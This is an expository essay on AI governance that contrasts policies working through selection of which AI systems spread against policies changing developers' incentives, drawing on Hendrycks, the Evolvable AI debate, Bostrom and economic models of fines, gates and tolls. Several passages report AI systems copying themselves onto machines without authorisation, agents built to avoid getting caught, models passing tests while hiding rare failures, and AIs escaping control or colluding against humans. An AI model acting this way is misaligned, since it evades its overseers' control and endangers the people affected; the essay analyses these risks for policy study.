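# Governing AI by Shaping What Spreads or by Changing Developers' Incentives

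## Two ways a policy can change which AI systems get built and used

AI governance is the effort to control which artificial intelligence systems people build and how they use them, through laws, agreements or company rules. Much of the writing on it starts from competition. Some authors, including the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, describe competition as an evolutionary process in which harmful systems may spread because they compete well. Others describe developers who take risks because they benefit from taking them. Policymakers who accept the evolutionary account will want to change what spreads, while those who accept the other will want to change what developers stand to gain or lose.

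Suppose a government fines every developer that releases a model without first testing it for dangerous behaviour. One developer starts testing because it costs less than the fines. Another keeps releasing untested models and pays the fines, which leaves it less money for chips and engineers, and it loses customers to more careful rivals. Either way, fewer of the models in use were released without testing. The industry's average would improve in both cases, so someone who looked only at the average could not tell which had happened.

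The developer that starts testing contributes to the policy's incentive effect, which is the part of its result that comes from actors changing their behaviour because the consequences they expect from it have changed. The developer that stays careless and shrinks contributes to the selection effect, which is the part that comes from changing which variants survive or grow while each variant behaves as before. A variant is any competing thing that selection acts on, such as a model version, an agent configuration (a model with its instructions and tools), a firm or a safety practice. The incentive effect depends on someone noticing the rule and comparing costs. The selection effect can reach a company whose managers never read the rule, but it takes time, and the company keeps releasing untested models while it declines.

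Character.AI, whose users chatted with AI characters, changed its conduct in this way in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the decision followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. No rival had to displace Character.AI for its product to change. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the episode cannot show how much the lawsuits alone contributed.

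A selection effect is easier to isolate from incentive effects in a laboratory. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. All twenty ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of play money, earned 100 for each answer and paid a fine of 500 if the answer was wrong, so three mistakes at the start would bankrupt it. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts. The agents were never told about the fine, had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not respond to it.

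Average accuracy still rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Selection may not explain the whole rise, because accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% when the experimenters removed agents at random, perhaps because rewording tends to make prompts more elaborate. Another version of the market had no fine for mistakes and charged agents for every token (roughly, every word fragment) they wrote, and accuracy fell to 10%. The agents that wrote least survived, and they also did the least working-out, so selection changed a trait that nobody had priced.

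### What selection needs, and where it could act on AI

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) explains why each one matters. There must be variation, or there is nothing to choose among. Variants must differ in how well they survive or how often they leave copies. These differences must also be heritable, meaning that they pass from one version or period to the next, so that selection can accumulate. Arthur illustrates accumulation with Richard Dawkins's example of a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Spinning every wheel afresh once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase, but keeping each correct letter as it came up would reduce that to about ten minutes. Selection on a developer's testing practices likewise accumulates little if those practices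 lapse whenever its staff turn over.

Arthur also gives the standard formula for the speed of selection. If a share p of a population has some trait, and the trait gives its holders a growth advantage s, the share changes in one generation by

Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp)

Suppose the holders are careful developers, and fines give them a 10% advantage in yearly growth. They gain about 2.4 percentage points of market share in the first year if they start with half the market, and about half a point if they start with a twentieth. If there are no careful developers, p is zero and the fines have no selection effect, however heavy they are. The incentive effect doesn't have this limit, because careless developers can become careful even if there are no careful ones to begin with.

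Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that AI systems increasingly meet the conditions because lines of models replicate through deployment and distillation (training a new model on an older one's output), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Meeting the conditions doesn't require a model to want to reproduce, but it does require more than competition. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that competitive pressure can exist where no adaptation is possible, and they attribute selection partly to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy. Those choices are part of the selection environment, which is everything that determines which AI systems, firms or practices people keep, copy and expand, and which they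 drop.

Selection could act at several levels. Inside a company, engineers produce many versions of a model and keep only some. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the things that evolve, because a successor inherits so much from its parent, such as its weights (the numbers set by training), architecture, training recipe or data. In the market, customers and investors choose among models. According to *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), models that score well on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, attract more use and therefore leave more descendants.

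Companies are a separate level of selection. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, recounts an argument from economics that firms whose decision-making procedures happen to promote profit survive, so those procedures become common even if nobody adopted them for that reason. Pettit adds that no such mechanism is evident for most social patterns. This caution applies with some force to states, the highest level. A state that regulates AI lightly might grow richer or stronger than its neighbours, but states are few and seldom disappear. If selection works on them at all, it probably works on their policies, as governments copy rules from countries that seem to be doing well.

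Selection at one level can also undo selection at another. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to separate the two. Applied to care in testing, with teams inside companies, it reads:

average growth × change in average care = covariance of company growth with company care + average covariance, inside companies, of team growth with team care

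Teams that skip tests may ship sooner and win budget from careful teams in the same company, which makes the covariance inside companies negative. Companies full of such teams may lose customers to careful companies, which makes the covariance between companies positive. The industry becomes more careful only if the gain between companies outweighs the loss inside them. When a team reforms, it changes the average in a way not captured by either covariance. The full Price equation has a further term for changes in the members themselves, which is where an incentive effect would appear. Harré notes that the equation makes no assumptions about causes, so it cannot show by itself that a policy produced the change.

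### Screens and sanctions

A policymaker cannot order an effect directly and has to choose an instrument. Pettit (1996), in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice*, distinguished two kinds, screens and sanctions. A screen is a rule that changes who or what may take part, or which options are available. A sanction attaches a reward or penalty to an option that stays available. For example, a rule that lets the sides in a trial reject a juror who has an interest in the outcome is a screen. Nobody needs to accuse the juror of dishonesty or monitor them afterwards. A screen can also add an option, such as letting a court take expert advice.

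Pettit wanted designers to try screens before sanctions. Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, explains why. A designer trying to control the most selfish people has to set rewards or penalties far larger than most people need, and these may worsen the conduct of people who were complying willingly. Someone leafing through a library book does not normally estimate the chance of stealing it undetected, but a conspicuous new penalty can make people weigh up an option they had not been considering. Workers under harsh controls may conclude that their managers see them as cheats, or that their colleagues must be cheating, and people who cooperate only if others do then have less reason to continue. Since no regulator sees everything, a person who complies only out of fear will stop when unobserved. Heavier penalties can therefore reduce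 compliance. They can also keep conscientious people out of a field altogether, while very high rewards attract the unscrupulous.

After screens, Pettit recommended sanctions that do not insult the people subject to them, with tougher ones in reserve for persistent offenders. His model was a ladder proposed by the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. In their example for business regulation, the authorities begin with persuasion and move to the next step only when the previous one fails. The last step is withdrawing the firm's licence, a sanction that also acts as a screen.

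Coates (1998), reviewing the volume that contains Pettit's chapter, notes that Pettit accepts that his claim about willing compliers needs empirical testing, yet regards the mere possibility of backfire as enough to reject designs aimed at deviants. That seems too quick, because a heavy fine that makes a few willing compliers less willing but deters many other people is still worth having. The effect of a fine may also differ within a single AI company. A board that already compares the cost of testing with the cost of delay has little unreflective compliance to lose, while a safety researcher on the staff may have a good deal.

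Escalating gradually from gentle to harsher instruments has a different problem. Tena-Sánchez reports an objection from Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, who studied environmental regulation. They argue that where one violation could cause an irreversible and catastrophic loss, regulators should apply several instruments at once instead of waiting for the gentle ones to fail. Braithwaite accepts that such exceptions exist. If some AI systems could do harm on that scale, the objection weakens the case for gradual escalation but not the case for screening first.

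### Why an instrument does not settle the route

Screens and sanctions are kinds of instrument, while selection and incentive effects are kinds of result, so the two pairs need not match. The usual sorting of AI policies roughly matches them anyway, putting screens with selection and sanctions with incentives. Compute controls go on the selection side. They work as a gate, a point where a developer must obtain something, in this case chips, before going on. The selection side also includes deployment tests, which a model must pass before release, and fitness criteria, the measures that in practice decide how widely a permitted system spreads, such as a ranking, a purchasing rule or user ratings. The incentive side includes liability for damage, agreements to hold back, and rules for decision-makers in AI companies, such as legal duties or conditions on their pay. Hammond and colleagues list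 restrictions on development and deployment alongside liability for harms, as responses to the same family of risks.

The matching fails even in the book that contains Pettit's chapter. According to Coates's summary, Geoffrey Brennan argued there that the form of a reward can help select who takes a job, so a university might attract people who love scholarship over people who mostly want money. Such a reward is a sanction in Pettit's sense, but it can improve the university without changing how any individual scholar behaves.

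A tax on AI can also work in both ways. Suppose a government taxes the computing power used to train any model that no outside body has tested. A developer that can arrange a test cheaply will do so to avoid the tax, which is an incentive effect. A developer that doesn't arrange one has higher costs, perhaps raises its prices, and loses business to competitors whose models have been tested, which is a selection effect. If investors are willing to cover the tax for years, it may have neither effect.

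Instead of a tax, a regulator could require developers to hold a licence before releasing a powerful model. The regulator rejects some applicants and so keeps their models off the market, which changes the mix of available models even though no applicant has reformed. Other developers anticipate the requirement and hire testers in order to qualify. Some may learn only how to look good during an inspection, which is also an incentive effect, though an unwelcome one. If every developer already meets the standard, the licence excludes nobody, but the prospect of losing it may still keep them from falling below the standard.

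The two effects can also reinforce each other. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing models or agents, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. A developer that starts testing to avoid a tax creates a new variant. If its later models inherit the benefit and customers prefer them, selection can spread a practice that began as a response to an incentive.

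The evolutionary and incentive accounts overlap so much that their disagreement might make little difference to policy. A regulator could adopt the same fine or licence on the basis of either account. It remains unclear whether the two accounts ever lead to different policies, and which toolkit has the better record where governments have relied on one or the other outside AI.

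## What writers who see AI as evolving recommend

If the evolutionary account of AI risk calls for distinct policies, its proponents should be recommending them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, since companies and armies under competitive pressure keep and copy whatever performs best. The second is that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. Suppose some companies instruct their AI agents not to break the law, while others instruct theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second group of agents has more options, so on the whole they perform better and more companies adopt them. A developer who builds a well-behaved agent cannot prevent this,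 because others will build agents that outperform it.

### Weakening the pressure to compete

Several of Hendrycks's remedies concern how developers build AIs. Developers could choose better training objectives, the scores that a model learns to raise. For example, an objective might train the model to simulate a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, and to act on the result of the delegates' bargaining. Developers could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions before an agent takes them, and build tools for inspecting the inner workings of neural networks.

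Hendrycks calls training objectives incentives, and illustrates how they go wrong with the story of a dog in Paris in 1908. People gave the dog a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and it began pushing children in. Unlike the dog, a model in training need not anticipate a reward. Training adjusts the model's weights in whatever direction raises its score, which is closer to breeding an animal than to rewarding one. In an appendix, Hendrycks also describes training objectives as a means of artificial selection.

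A conscience module fits neither route. It creates a safer variant, but its spread depends on whether customers want it or the law requires it. Inspection tools do help with selection, because they could let people discard dangerous models that behave well in tests. Test results can mislead, as they did when Volkswagen installed software that made its cars run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

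Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, approving each design before it enters service, and notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years. Like a licence, such approval could work either by shaping which systems spread or by changing developers' incentives. Hendrycks also wants treaties to limit AI's risks, as existing treaties do for nuclear and chemical weapons. Treaties would mainly change incentives, since a state has less reason to race if it expects its rivals to hold back.

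A less familiar proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs, overseen by people, that would act together against any AI trying to dominate the rest. The threat of retaliation would give AIs that can foresee it an incentive not to try, and shutting down offenders would select against such behavior. Hendrycks concedes that the coalition would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against humans.

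Hendrycks's paper closes with three suggestions. The first is more safety research, which would help people "cull unsafe AI agents", a form of selection. The second is unprecedented cooperation between companies and between nations, which would change incentives by removing competitive pressure. The third is to give AIs no rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs survive and multiply. This suggestion depends more on evolutionary reasoning than the other two. Unlike an objection to AI rights based on the belief that AIs feel nothing, Hendrycks's would still apply if evidence of feeling appeared, which is presumably why the same suggestion includes not building AIs that can suffer.

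Hendrycks's argument about natural selection ends with a call for cooperation, and his answer to one objection explains why. The objection is that people choose which AIs to build, so the process is artificial selection, like dog breeding. Hendrycks replies that the people nominally in control mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, and he therefore finds the distinction between artificial and natural selection unhelpful. If that is right, a regulator can do little about which AIs people select without changing their incentives.

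Hendrycks argues that selection will be stronger if AIs adapt quickly, if many different ones exist, or if competition is intense. A government could try to act on any of these conditions. His closing suggestions address competition, but none of them directly limits how often new versions appear or how many different AIs exist.

Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made similar recommendations in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), whose chapter on AI races includes the evolutionary argument. The chapter recommends safety regulation, documentation of training data, human oversight of high-stakes decisions, AI for cyberdefence, international coordination, and public control of general-purpose AI. It argues for regulation on the basis of incentives, since companies will develop safety measures more willingly if they cannot sell their products without them and their rivals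 face the same rule. Public control comes closest to a selection measure, because the market would no longer choose among the most general systems. But the proposal does not depend on the evolutionary argument, as governments have taken over railways and power stations for other reasons.

### Controlling copying and inheritance

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels proposed a more distinctive programme. In the abstract of their paper, *Evolvable AI*, which The Living Library reproduces, they distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as when engineers generate many versions of a prompt and keep the best. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

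In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of the paper, describes one of its examples of an ecosystem, a simulation called Tierra. Small programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved without anyone designing them, and then parasites of those parasites. Tierra shows what uncontrolled copying can produce, but because the programs stayed inside a sealed environment, it isn't evidence that AI agents would escape into such a situation.

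Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose placing controls on replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages.

Gating replication means requiring human permission before an AI system can copy itself. An agent that rented a server and installed a copy of itself there without permission would bypass the gate, even if both copies were harmless. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, reports that the authors want this control to be centralised and complete, partly because they expect imperfect control to favour the systems that evade it.

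Treating variants as genetic material means controlling a model's descendants as well as its copies. People often alter an existing model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of data), attaching an adapter (a small file of extra weights), or merging it with another model. Each result inherits much of its parent's behaviour, perhaps including faults that nobody has found. A regulator who takes this view would want to know a model's ancestry as well as its test scores. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) would therefore require developers to keep lineage records.

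The proposal to reshape selection pressures is much less specific. It sets a goal that a government could pursue with fines, release tests or purchasing rules, all of which people already recommend for other reasons.

### Whether AI is still domesticated

Boudry and Simon Friederich had already challenged Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*). They accept that AI systems can meet the conditions for natural selection, but deny that this makes them selfish. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. At present companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so AI is being domesticated, as in the breeder scenario. It would become dangerous if it went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

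The two sides disagree about how near that is. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry answers that people chose the tests, two sets of programming problems, and that an agent's scores largely determine whether it has offspring. Boudry seems right on that point, because the machine automates the production of variants but people still set the fitness criterion.

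Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. Müller and colleagues say that easy copying and many independent selectors make this look "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Companies may select for docility, but downstream platforms may select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different tastes, rather than a central authority, also bred medieval crops and dogs, and that such variety should make AIs less likely to all converge on one selfish type. This reply works only to the extent that tastes differ. If users want many different things from AI but nearly all prefer systems that are cheap and hard to stop using, selection will favor those traits across the whole population.

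Boudry compares an AI bred to be addictive with a cigarette, whose harm comes from the manufacturer's pursuit of profit. A government can tax or sue a manufacturer. In a true ecosystem, there may be nobody whose incentives a government could change, so it could only control the copying itself. A government therefore has less need for special evolutionary measures when identifiable breeders control more of AI's evolution.

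Müller and colleagues also doubt that AI's breeders will keep control. Farmers selected for milk in cattle and cob size in maize, and neither trait helps the organism escape. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape. Boudry counters that decades of selection for playing strength have not made chess computers any harder to control.

A standard formula from quantitative genetics, the study of inherited traits that vary by degree, helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose people copy models partly for their capability and partly for their controllability, and measure each trait in standard deviations. If models pass both traits on faithfully, then in each generation

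change in average controllability = b × r + d

where b is the advantage in copying that capability brings, d is the advantage that controllability brings, and r is the correlation between the two traits. For chess programs r may be close to zero, perhaps because they can do nothing except play chess. An agent that writes software and operates other computers has more ways to use its ability against its owner's wishes, so chess is weak evidence about it. Suppose r is −0.3. Controllability then declines unless d is more than three-tenths of b. Selection for capability therefore need not erode control even when the traits conflict, provided that people also select firmly enough for control.

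Boudry thinks that developers are selecting for well-behaved AI, because they retrain models that misbehave and newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But these scores only reflect how a model behaves during testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that evaluation of increasingly complex AI will be "phenotypic", meaning that testers see behaviour without understanding what produces it, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, ten thousand independent trials have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders never understood the genetics of dogs either. That is true, but a badly bred dog harms few people before someone notices the problem, so breeders could learn from their mistakes.

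The July reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto machines without authorisation. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. A system that can copy itself is also not yet a population of competing systems. But domestication includes control over reproduction, so the experiments count against Boudry's claim that AI has been completely domesticated.

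Despite their differences, both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, the measure that follows most directly from evolutionary theory. Boudry endorses the ban but thinks current methods are nowhere near producing a feral population. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation as a precaution, because the worst outcome experts consider possible is the collapse of human society. Boudry distrusts the precautionary principle because people who apply it tend to ignore what is lost by forgoing a technology, and cites the deaths from air pollution where fear of nuclear power kept fossil fuels in use, but allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify a special rule.

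This agreement is limited. Boudry's ban applies to agents that reproduce by themselves outside human supervision. Complete central control over reproduction would presumably also cover a hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model, modifies it and shares the result, whom Boudry would call one breeder among many. The sides also differ on what would happen if the ban failed. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs hunting feral ones. Müller and colleagues fear that humans could permanently lose such a contest.

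### Taxing a type of mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a different way to control evolution in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which considers digital minds as well as biological humans. He feared that competition might eliminate minds that spend part of their resources on enjoyment or conversation, leaving only minds that do nothing but work and reproduce. One remedy he proposed was to change the fitness function, the relation between a type's characteristics and its success, by taxing the types that would otherwise take over and subsidising those worth preserving.

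Suppose that minds devoted entirely to work increase their wealth by 5% a year, and minds that also enjoy themselves by 3%. If the two groups start out equally rich, a tax that lowers the workers' growth by 1.5 percentage points can pay for a subsidy that raises the others' by 1.5 points. The workers' wealth then grows at 3.5% and the others' at 4.5%, so the others' share of the total rises even if no mind changes how it lives. This policy uses financial incentives to influence which kind of mind spreads, though some workers might also take up hobbies to qualify for the subsidy.

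The scheme fails if a country can opt out, because its workers would keep growing in number at 5% and eventually outnumber everyone else. Bostrom therefore concluded that controlling evolution might require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. Hendrycks recommends a less extreme form of cooperation for much the same reason. Selection between countries can undo a policy that makes careful actors less competitive than careless ones elsewhere.

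### What the evolutionary argument adds

Most of these recommendations do not depend on seeing AI as evolving. Approval before release, safety research, treaties, taxes and subsidies would fit equally well in a programme based on developers' incentives. The ban on self-replicating agents can also be justified without appealing to evolution, since a computer worm can do great damage just by making exact copies of itself.

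But the evolutionary argument for the ban covers more cases. A security engineer might tolerate an agent that spread slowly and did no harm. Müller and colleagues would have reason to stop it if its copies varied and passed on their variations, because its descendants might become harmful. Similarly, a regulator concerned only with incentives would ask whether a fine-tuned model is safe and who pays if it isn't. One concerned with evolution would also ask which models it came from, what it may have inherited from them, and who may make further models from it.

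The evolutionary writers therefore mainly add control over copying and inheritance, along with Hendrycks's reason for withholding rights from AIs. Such control is a small share of what they recommend, and it matters most if modified copies of AIs start to spread without anyone choosing them.

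## When the two routes give the same advice and when they do not

Regulators who support a fine for different reasons might still disagree about its size, when it should start and what else is needed for it to work. Economists have argued since 1950 about a similar question, whether firms must be rational for a market to respond to prices.

### Markets that respond when nobody calculates

The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, doubted that firms could maximise profit even if they wanted to, because the outcome of any action is uncertain and a firm cannot know beforehand which will earn the most. Firms that make a profit still stay in business while the others disappear, whatever reasoning lay behind their choices. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, not earn the highest possible profit.

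Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road. If the petrol supplies move to another road, traffic starts moving there instead, although no traveller has changed route. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that this made no difference to how many people the firm employs. Firms that happen to use little labour for the capital they have now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. A survey of employers would not detect the change. In the same way, every AI developer could truthfully tell a government that a fine had not altered its conduct, even while the fine was making the industry more careful.

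Alchian concluded that foresight is sufficient but not necessary for such a response. The response does depend on variety among firms. Firms also adapt, mainly by copying what their successful rivals seem to have in common, and an imperfect copy is occasionally an improvement. Imitation here corresponds to heredity, and innovation to mutation.

Gary Becker, in *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish translation of a 1962 article, extended the argument to buyers. Some of his imaginary households buy at random from whatever they can afford, while others are inert and buy what they bought last time if they still can. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains the result with a grocery budget. When onions become more expensive, baskets with many onions become unaffordable, so even random shoppers buy fewer on average. Inert households that used to buy many onions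 also have to cut back. In one of Becker's calculations, a 10% rise in price reduces an inert population's purchases by about 30%.

Firms face a comparable limit, because they cannot go on making losses unless they have income from elsewhere. Becker thought the survival argument's real achievement was to show this limit, and that it was easy to find counterexamples to the stronger claim that surviving firms must behave as if they maximised profit. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) supplies one. In its model, all rational agents make the same best choice, so a single misfortune can eliminate them together, while agents who choose badly make different choices and some survive. We therefore can't infer from AI companies' survival that they calculate well. In empirical studies, ordinary firms often appear to depart from profit maximisation, as Dasgupta (2009) notes in *Supply Theory*.

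If limited budgets and the risk of bankruptcy make developers respond to incentives, the response should be weaker where neither constrains them. In *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two largest AI start-ups, Michael Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895 billion to computing power against sales running at $81 billion a year, and OpenAI $750 billion against about $70 billion. Companies can presumably make such commitments only because investors expect far larger sales later. Investors that patient might also pay a careless developer's fines for years.

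Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", but Sundstrom (2014) cautions that this shows which way a market responds, not that the outcome is efficient. A fine could therefore make an industry more careful without making it careful enough. In *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Langlois (2009) recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker still relied on rational behaviour to explain where prices come from. That objection matters less for a fine, since a government sets the amount.

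### Tolls that work however drivers adjust

William Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, proved a more exact result about traffic. A planner wants to reduce congestion but cannot see which route each driver takes or how much delay each would tolerate. The planner gives every street a toll that depends only on how many drivers are using it. In the simplest version,

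toll = u × c′(u)

where u is the number of drivers on the street and c′(u) is the extra delay that one more driver causes each of them. If 1,000 drivers use a street and another car would slow each of them by a hundredth of a minute, the toll is worth ten minutes of driving.

Sandholm assumes that better-than-average routes tend to gain drivers, and that drivers don't all stay put while someone could do better by switching. Drivers needn't find their best route each time they switch. Traffic then settles into the most efficient pattern from any starting point, as long as the delay on a street doesn't level off too sharply as the street fills up. This happens because, with these tolls in place, a switch benefits the driver only if it also benefits drivers as a whole. Any process that leads drivers towards beneficial switches therefore leads to the same pattern, and the planner needn't know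 which process they follow.

This is one of the strongest cases for ignoring the difference between selection and incentives. The same reasoning suggests that if a government charged developers for the harm each release was likely to do to others, the industry would become more careful, whether because managers compared costs or because careless companies shrank. The reasoning is harder to apply to AI than to roads, because a planner can count cars and time journeys, but nobody can measure a model's expected harm nearly as well.

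Sandholm also points out two limits. First, under the replicator dynamic, the standard equation for evolution by differential growth, a route that nobody uses at the start never gains a driver, so the theorem holds only if every route is already in use. Second, the planner is perfectly patient and cares only about where traffic ends up. An impatient planner would prefer larger tolls because they speed up adjustment, although they might also keep too many people off the roads. AI regulators have good reason to be impatient, since untested models can do harm while the industry is still adjusting.

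### A worked example

Suppose that careful developers earn 8 per round and fast ones earn 10, because testing takes time. Each type grows in proportion to its earnings, and careful developers start with 1% of the market. The odds of being careful are then 1 to 99, and they fall by a fifth every round. Now the government imposes an expected fine of f per round on fast developers. After n rounds,

odds of being careful = (1/99) × (8 / (10 − f))ⁿ

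A fine of 3 leaves fast developers with 7, so the odds rise by a factor of 8/7 each round and become even after about 35 rounds. If developers instead choose whichever practice pays better, the same fine makes them all switch immediately.

| Policy | Rounds until half the market is careful, by selection alone | If every developer picks the better-paying practice |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | Never | All are fast |
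| Fine of 1 | Never, but the decline is slower | All are fast |
| Fine of 2.1 | 366 | All are careful at once |
| Fine of 3 | 35 | All are careful at once |
| Fine of 6 | 7 | All are careful at once |
| Gate that stops 90% of fast projects, no fine | 3 | All are careful at once |

The gate works so quickly because it reduces a fast developer's average earnings to 1, which makes the odds rise eightfold each round. A fine of 9 would change market shares at the same speed, but the gate also removes 90% of fast projects in the first round, before any market share has moved. Under the fine of 3, about 85% of all projects over the 35 rounds would be fast if nobody changed their behaviour and the number of projects stayed constant. Although both policies eventually produce a careful industry, this difference matters if one untested model could do irreversible damage.

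Real developers probably fall between the two columns. Suppose the fine is 3 and one in ten fast developers reconsiders each round and becomes careful. Careful developers then reach half the market in 6 rounds. They would take 7 if the fine had no effect on growth, so nearly all the speed comes from the few who reconsider. When careful developers are rare and their advantage is small, even a slow response to incentives spreads careful development faster than selection does.

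How long selection takes also depends on what counts as a round. Sandholm notes that the replicator equation can describe people imitating successful others, in which case no firm has to fail. Selection then acts on practices, even though the firms that copy them are changing what they do. Thirty-five rounds might take decades if careless companies have to go bankrupt, but only about three years if developers copy one another's methods every month.

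### The size and timing of a penalty

A developer who compares earnings has reason to avoid haste once the fine exceeds 2, the gain from haste, and a larger fine makes no further difference. Under selection, a larger fine works faster, and if a round lasts a year, a fine barely above 2 achieves almost nothing in a human lifetime. Someone who expects developers to respond to incentives would therefore look for the smallest fine that works, while someone who doubts that they respond would want a much larger fine or a gate.

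Under selection, even a small fine slows the decline of careful developers. If they start with half the market, their share falls to about 10% after ten rounds without a fine, but only to about 24% with a fine of 1. The same fine has no effect if developers simply choose whatever is most profitable. In practice the difference is less sharp, because some developers gain more from haste than others. If their gains are spread evenly between 0 and 4, a fine of 3 leads three-quarters of them to choose care.

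Regulators would have trouble finding the threshold for frontier AI (the most capable models). If a new model raised Anthropic's sales by a tenth, each week of delay would cost the company about $156 million in sales, based on Parekh's sales figure, but the true amount depends on what rivals release in the meantime. A regulator that underestimated it would set the fine too low to deter a company that calculated it correctly. This uncertainty favours gates, which don't require the regulator to know how much a company gains by releasing sooner.

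Stronger price competition also makes selection act faster, whether it favors careful or fast developers. Nick Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge even without winning much of the market. Suppose that cheap alternatives cut every developer's earnings by 4, leaving careful developers with 4 and fast ones with 6. The fine needed to make a calculating developer choose care is still 2. But a fine of 3 would now bring careful developers to half the market in 16 rounds instead of 35, because it takes a larger share of what fast developers earn. Without a fine, the thinner margins would make careful developers disappear sooner.

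The incentive toolkit has a clear advantage when a government has announced a penalty but not yet levied it. The announcement alone doesn't change anyone's earnings, so it has no effect through selection. If the fine of 3 begins only after five rounds, careful developers shrink to about 0.3% of the market while they wait, and then need 43 rounds to reach half. Developers who look ahead can start testing before the fine takes effect, and if everyone complies, nobody pays it.

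The size of AI companies' computing commitments suggests that they plan years ahead, but not necessarily that they take future fines seriously. A company can plan carefully for demand and still expect lobbyists to defeat a rule. Developers who plan ahead may also rush to release untested models before a gate takes effect, so a government that announces one in advance may need interim limits on releases.

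Investors can also act on an announcement. If they expect fines to ruin careless companies, they may move their money to careful ones before any company has paid a fine. The careful companies then grow and the careless ones shrink, without any of them changing how they work. This is selection among developers, but it depends on investors' foresight.

### What there is to select, and whether it lasts

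Selection cannot spread a practice that nobody follows, and it works nearly as badly when the practice is extremely rare. With one careful developer in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the fine of 3 takes 69 rounds and the fine of 6 takes 14. If there were no careful developers, a gate would still stop 90% of fast projects, but no careful ones would replace them. A government might accept that outcome for a very dangerous kind of system but not for a useful one.

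Incentives such as a subsidy, a contract or a legal duty could persuade a first company to adopt the practice. Alchian allows that useful practices can also arise by accident, when firms copy their rivals imperfectly, but waiting for such accidents is a poor policy. The condition applies to each practice separately, so a regulator can use selection to spread a test that some companies already run, even if it must pay for the invention of another.

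The example also assumes that careful developers stay careful. Let h be the share of careful developers that remain careful from one model generation to the next. When they are rare, they gain ground only if

8h > 10 − f

With a fine of 3, at least seven-eighths of careful developers must keep the practice each round for it to spread. If a fifth of them lapse each round, their share declines under that fine but still grows under a fine of 6. Even if only 5% lapse each round, the fine of 3 can never bring their share of the market above 60%, and the fine of 6 can never bring it above 90%. Developers who respond to the penalty don't need to inherit anything, because they face the same choice with every new model. Poor inheritance therefore favours incentives, or a gate that checks each new model.

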